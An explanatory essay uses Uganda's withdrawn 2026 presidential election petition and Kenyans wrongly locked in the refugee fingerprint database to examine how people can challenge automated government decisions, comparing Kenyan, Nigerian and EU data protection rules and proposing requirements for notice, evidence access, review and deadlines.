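Robert Kasibante of the National Peasants Party came sixth in Uganda's presidential election of January 2026, with 33,440 votes to President Museveni's 7,946,772. He brought the only petition against the result, alleging bribery, violence, and voting at more than 15,000 polling stations that the commission had never officially listed.

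Before the main hearing, he asked the Supreme Court to make the Electoral Commission release the data from its biometric kits, scanners and servers for a forensic audit. The data might also have shown why so many kits wouldn't start on election morning.

The judges were due to rule on access on 6 February. Instead, they called the lawyers into a boardroom to discuss Kasibante's application to withdraw. Sanyu FM's *Supreme Court Halts Forensic Data Ruling as Kasibante Applies to Withdraw Petition* reports that he had sold property to pay for the case, and that political parties had promised him money and evidence but delivered neither. He gave these costs:

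| Purpose | Ugandan shillings | US dollars (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the February stage | At least 3 billion | 0.9 million |
| Taking the petition to judgment | About 7 billion | 2.1 million |
| A nationwide forensic audit | 18.5 billion | 5.5 million |

The audit figure of 18.5 billion shillings comes from Nexus Media's *Supreme Court Dismisses 2026 Presidential Petition After Kasibante Withdraws Case* (2026). The 7 billion can't include an audit at that price, and Kasibante does not seem to have published a breakdown of either sum. But the audit would come to only about 365,000 shillings (US$110) per polling station, which isn't absurd, and the total is 7% of what the commission paid for the kits.

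Kasibante would have needed more time as well as money. If the court had granted access on 6 February, he would have had a week before his written submissions were due, and his experts would have had to examine about 15,600 kits a day to finish all 109,142. The court had planned to give judgment on 18 February.

On 26 February all nine judges let him withdraw, so they never ruled on access. Odeng and Anyoli (2026) report in *Why Supreme Court has declared Museveni validly elected President* that the judges noted he couldn't have paid for the audit even with access.

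The judges split only over legal costs. Under Ugandan law, a petitioner who withdraws "shall be liable" for the other side's costs. According to the news site Plus News, eight judges held that they could still choose whether to award costs, and that making Kasibante pay would not serve the public interest. Justice Christopher Madrama dissented because Parliament had written the rule. Nile Post's *Supreme Court Approves Withdrawal of Kasibante Presidential Petition* (2026) reports that he called sparing poorer litigants "populist". Madrama's reading fits the wording better, but his rule would deter any candidate without rich backers.

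Kasibante's case had other weaknesses. Three days before the planned ruling, his lawyers couldn't name any of the allegedly illegal polling stations, according to Nile Post's *Kasibante Lawyers Struggle to Name Allegedly Illegal Polling Stations in Supreme Court* (2026). Enoch Barata, a lawyer for Museveni's party, argued that a petitioner should have his proof when he files. That demand is fair for polling stations, which anyone can visit, but impossible to meet for server logs, which only the commission holds. Even the commission's lawyer said he was disappointed that the court had lost the chance to set a precedent.

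### Twelve polling stations

A much easier test could have settled whether forged result forms had given Museveni his victory. He had about 2.4 million votes more than the half he needed to avoid a second round. If a forger could move 200 votes to him on each form, which is nearly every vote at an average station, producing that margin would have taken about 12,000 false forms, or 24% of the total. A random sample of 12 stations would have had a 96% chance of including at least one false form.

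Recounting the ballots at 12 stations, or even 100, would have cost a tiny fraction of 18.5 billion shillings. A recount would not have detected bribery or intimidation, and it would have worked only if nobody had tampered with the ballot boxes since the count.

A Ugandan court has since ordered something similar. In October 2026, nine months after the vote, the High Court in Mubende ordered a recount at 29 polling stations in a dispute over a parliamentary seat, allAfrica reports. The losing candidate had challenged specific figures at 14 of them, and the court was to draw the other 15 by lot. It apparently drew only from stations the petition mentioned, so the recount can't reveal much about the rest of the constituency.

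Two weeks earlier, another judge had refused to let Fred Nyanzi Ssentamu see the original result forms and other records from 73 polling stations in Kampala. He alleged that somebody had added votes for his opponent at 53 of them and switched votes at the other 20. But he hadn't shown the court the copies his own agents had allegedly received, and the judge called his request a "fishing expedition", according to allAfrica.

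She was right about the forms, since party agents collect copies so that a candidate can make this comparison. She was harder on him over the scanner printouts and the officials' report books, which he could see only after pointing to a specific discrepancy in documents that the commission held.

### Kenyans in the refugee database

In October 2023 Farrah Budhul Uleh went to a government office in Garissa, in north-eastern Kenya, to replace a lost identity card. Officials took his fingerprints. When he came back for the new card, they told him they had revoked his ID because his prints were in the refugee database, according to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication.

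Uleh was born in Kenya. In 2009, during a severe drought, he took his hungry family to the refugee camps at Dadaab and claimed to be from Somalia. Many other Kenyan Somalis had done the same since the 1990s to get food, medical care or schooling. Relatives often registered children as refugees, and the children found out only when they applied for an ID card at 18.

*Navigating the legal landscape of double registration in Kenya* (Gitahi, 2024) explains that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, introduced fingerprinting in about 2007 to stop people collecting extra rations. The Kenyan government took over the database in 2016. Officials checked the fingerprints of everyone who applied for an ID card against it and refused anyone who matched. This affected an estimated 40,000 Kenyans.

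The software matched the fingerprints correctly. The mistake was to assume that everyone in the refugee database was foreign. Human Rights Watch (2025) reports that UNHCR had registered roughly 278,000 Somalis and about 40,000 Kenyan Somalis, so about one in eight of these people was Kenyan. The share was probably far higher among those who applied for a Kenyan ID card, because few real refugees would apply. A more accurate fingerprint matcher would only have led to more citizens being treated as foreign.

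Without an ID card, a Kenyan can't open a bank account, register a SIM card, take a formal job or vote. One man told Human Rights Watch that he had finished a college course but couldn't formally graduate, because he needed an ID to rent the gown.

### Cleared, but still in the database

People had no procedure for asking to have their profiles removed from the database. To find out whether they were in it, some people told officials they had lost their ID cards, because applying for a replacement triggered a fingerprint check.

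The government started vetting rounds in 2015 and 2019 to find the real citizens. Applicants complained that the committees demanded their grandparents' identity cards and birth certificates. Coda Story, a news site, reports that many young men stayed away because they feared interrogation by security agents looking for members of the militant group Al-Shabaab. *Government commence process to de-register Kenyans from UNHCR* (Hajir, 2023) reports that in 2023 the Interior Ministry handed the vetting to local security and intelligence committees, which is unlikely to have eased that fear.

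Biometrics were again an obstacle. The Elephant describes a man who failed the 2019 vetting because the government's database listed him as having "deformed fingers". He tried again in 2023 and got his card in 2025.

Since 2021, it has also been a crime in Kenya for a citizen to knowingly register as a refugee, punishable by up to three years in prison. Someone who wants to correct the record may therefore have to admit to what is now an offence. Gitahi knew of no prosecutions, and UNHCR says it persuaded the government not to bring any, but a frightened applicant may not know that.

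Passing the vetting did not always help. Sahal Abdi Amin's uncle had registered him as a refugee when he was eight. A vetting committee cleared him in August 2020, but his name was still in the database in January 2025, according to the High Court of Kenya's *Haki na Sheria Initiative & 3 others v Attorney General* (2025). He sued in 2021 with two other people and Haki na Sheria, a rights group in Garissa. They said thousands more were in the same position, although The Star (2022) reports that about 12,000 people in Garissa had received their cards by May 2022.

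The government argued that the petitioners had caused their own problem by lying. Judge John Onyiego replied that they had lied out of desperation, and that lying does not strip anyone of citizenship by birth. He gave the government 60 days to remove everyone it had already cleared and six months to start vetting the rest, but he refused to declare unvetted people citizens.

A year later, Haki na Sheria told The Elephant that the government did no vetting within the 60 days and started only small exercises in October 2025. *Stateless at Home* (Okata, 2026) quotes Kenya's refugee commissioner, Mercy Mwasaru, as saying that the government had cleared at least 14,000 people since 2019 and had 26,000 to go. At about 2,000 a year, the rest would take another 13 years. Uleh got his card back in August 2025, 22 months after he lost it.

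Mwasaru says that the work is slow because security agencies have to check for fraud. The state has good reason to give Kenyan ID cards only to Kenyans, but fraud checks can't explain why people like Amin were still waiting years after the committees had finished checking them. President Ruto's 2025 decision to scrap the special ID vetting of Kenyan Somalis (Kujenga Amani, 2025) doesn't by itself remove anyone's fingerprints from the refugee database.

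### Before the polls close

If a biometric kit rejects a voter, she has only hours to challenge the decision. A court can't restore a vote she didn't cast, so only the presiding officer can review the rejection in time to help. Kenyan officials could check voters by hand in 2022, but Uganda's rules for 2026 included no instructions for officials when a voter had failed both the fingerprint and the face scan.

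If the officer still refuses, a provisional ballot can preserve her claim. Under a 2002 American law, a voter whose eligibility is in doubt in a federal election can fill in a ballot that officials keep separate. They count it only if they later confirm that she was entitled to vote. This lets her vote on time and gives officials a few days to investigate.

Provisional ballots have drawbacks. If only one person in a village casts one, counting it there would reveal her vote, so officials first have to mix it with ballots from other places. A very close result would also have to wait until the provisional ballots were counted. But in Uganda in 2026, even 68,000 of them (one or two per station) could not have changed the winner.

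Kenya could do something similar with identity cards by issuing a temporary one, with full rights, to anyone who shows a birth certificate and a parent's ID. The state could cancel the card if vetting showed that the holder wasn't Kenyan, but it can't undo the harm to someone who went five years without a job because they had no card.

### Evidence and procedure

*Ballot-Marking Devices Cannot Ensure the Will of the Voters* (Appel, DeMillo and Stark, 2020) gives names to Appel and Stark's two standards of public evidence for voting systems. A system is *contestable* if it reveals when a software error has changed the outcome, and *defensible* if officials can prove that a correct outcome is correct.

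Uganda's vote count could have met both standards, because there were paper ballots to recount. Its biometric checks did much worse, because most of the evidence about them was in the commission's own machines. This made it hard for the commission to prove to anyone else that the checks were sound, or for Kasibante to prove that they weren't.

Research on contestable AI focuses more on procedure. In *Contestable AI by Design*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2022) reviewed earlier proposals and identified features that let people dispute a system's decisions, including explanations, a way to request human review, and tools that outsiders can use to scrutinise the system.

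Government agencies need to give people access to evidence and have a procedure for acting on it. Amin had his birth certificate, his parents' identity cards and a clearance letter, which was good evidence, but no official acted on it. Kasibante's case had nine judges and a timetable, but he couldn't get the evidence.

### What data protection law offers

Kenya's *Data Protection Act* (2019) gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent, and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. An agency that makes such a decision must tell the person in writing. The person can then ask it to reconsider or to make a new decision that isn't solely automated.

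Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 has a similar rule, and Article 86 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach:

| | Kenya | Nigeria | EU, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which decisions? | Those made "without any human involvement" | Those based solely on automated processing | Those based on a high-risk AI system's output, even if an official decides |
| What can the person demand? | Reconsideration or a new decision | Human intervention, a chance to give her view and a way to contest the decision | A clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
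| By when? | Within a "reasonable period" | No fixed time | No fixed time |

Kenya's *Data Protection (General) Regulations* (2022) define automated decisions narrowly, so an agency could try to avoid the rule by having an official click "confirm" on every refusal. The EU's top court has interpreted a similar rule in European data protection law more strictly. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

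Article 86 closes this gap but gives the person only a right to an explanation, so she must use another law to get the decision changed. The delay to the Act's high-risk rules also makes it uncertain whether anyone can use the right before December 2027.

Kenya's rules on correcting data look much stronger. If an agency accepts a request, it has 14 days to correct the data, free of charge, and if it refuses, it must give written reasons. Gitahi argues that such rights could have let people fix the refugee records before UNHCR handed them over. That may be true of adults, but children who didn't know they were in the database couldn't have asked for a correction.

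Even now these rules may not help them. The regulations exempt civil registration bodies, which have their own regulations and presumably include the office that issues ID cards. The Act also exempts processing necessary for national security or the public interest. The government could use either exemption against someone like Uleh.

### Seven requirements

The cases suggest seven things that a person needs to challenge an automated decision. A ministry could check each with a simple question:

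| Requirement | Question to ask | Where it was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that a machine decided | Can people find out without a trick? | Kenyans who had to pretend to lose their cards |
| Reasons specific to the case | Does the letter name the fact that decided it? | Zimbabwe, where the commission could delete voters without telling them |
| Access to the record | Can she see it before her time to appeal runs out? | Uganda's petition, with a week at most |
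| A reviewer with power | Can the reviewer change the record itself? | Kenya's vetting committees |
| A deadline shorter than the harm | What will she lose while she waits? | Kenya's ID cards |
| Publicly funded expertise | Could someone with no savings use it? | Uganda's forensic audit |
| Burden of proof on whoever holds the records | Who loses if a record is missing? | Kenya's demand for grandparents' documents |

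If an agency doesn't answer by the deadline, the person should win, at least provisionally. When Kenya's government missed the High Court's 60-day deadline, the applicants kept waiting. Deadlines should be shorter where delay does more harm. Someone whose grant buys this month's food needs an answer within days, or payments that continue until she gets one.

The state could pay for experts without funding whatever audit a challenger wants. A court could appoint the experts itself, as Kenya's Supreme Court did in 2017, and start with a small sample. Setting aside 1% of the price of its biometric kits would have given Uganda about 2.7 billion shillings for this, which is too little for Kasibante's audit but probably plenty for a sample.

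The burden of proof can't rest entirely on the state either. If a woman was born at home and nobody registered the birth, officials have no record that could prove she isn't Kenyan. It seems fairer to ask her for a specific claim they can check, such as her mother's name and ID number. Officials would then have to look up the mother in their files and either accept the claim or explain in writing why it is wrong.

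### What if everybody appeals?

Only people who have been refused can appeal, so the number of refusals limits the work of reviewing appeals. This limit holds even if easy review invites many false claims, which critics usually object would delay the honest ones. A ministry that needs 34 officials to review all 2,000 of its weekly refusals would need nine if one person in four appealed.

The problem is harder if payments continue during the appeal, since even people who know they don't qualify then have a reason to appeal. Suppose 2,000 people lose a monthly grant of 370 rand, all of them appeal, and 400 turn out to be eligible. If everyone is paid for one more month, 592,000 rand goes to the 1,600 who aren't eligible, or 1,480 rand for each eligible person protected. A government might reasonably decide that this is too much for a small grant but worth it for someone's only income.

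American credit card customers can already dispute a charge and withhold the disputed amount while the card company investigates. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) discusses the law that allows this, which gives the company at most 90 days to finish its investigation. Some customers abuse this right, but card companies still issue cards.

Agencies can also group appeals. If 100 people object to the same rule, a senior reviewer can decide the point once and apply the answer to everyone it affects, including those who never appealed. The Kenyan government could have done this as soon as it knew that being in the refugee database didn't prove someone was foreign.

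Election petitions carry a greater risk of abuse, because a losing candidate may want to keep the result in doubt for as long as possible. Refusing access to the records doesn't prevent that and may help him, since nobody can then show that he is wrong. A recount at a few randomly chosen polling stations would take a day or two. If it found nothing wrong, the court could dismiss that part of the petition. The court could also make candidates who invent evidence pay costs, but not those who run out of money.
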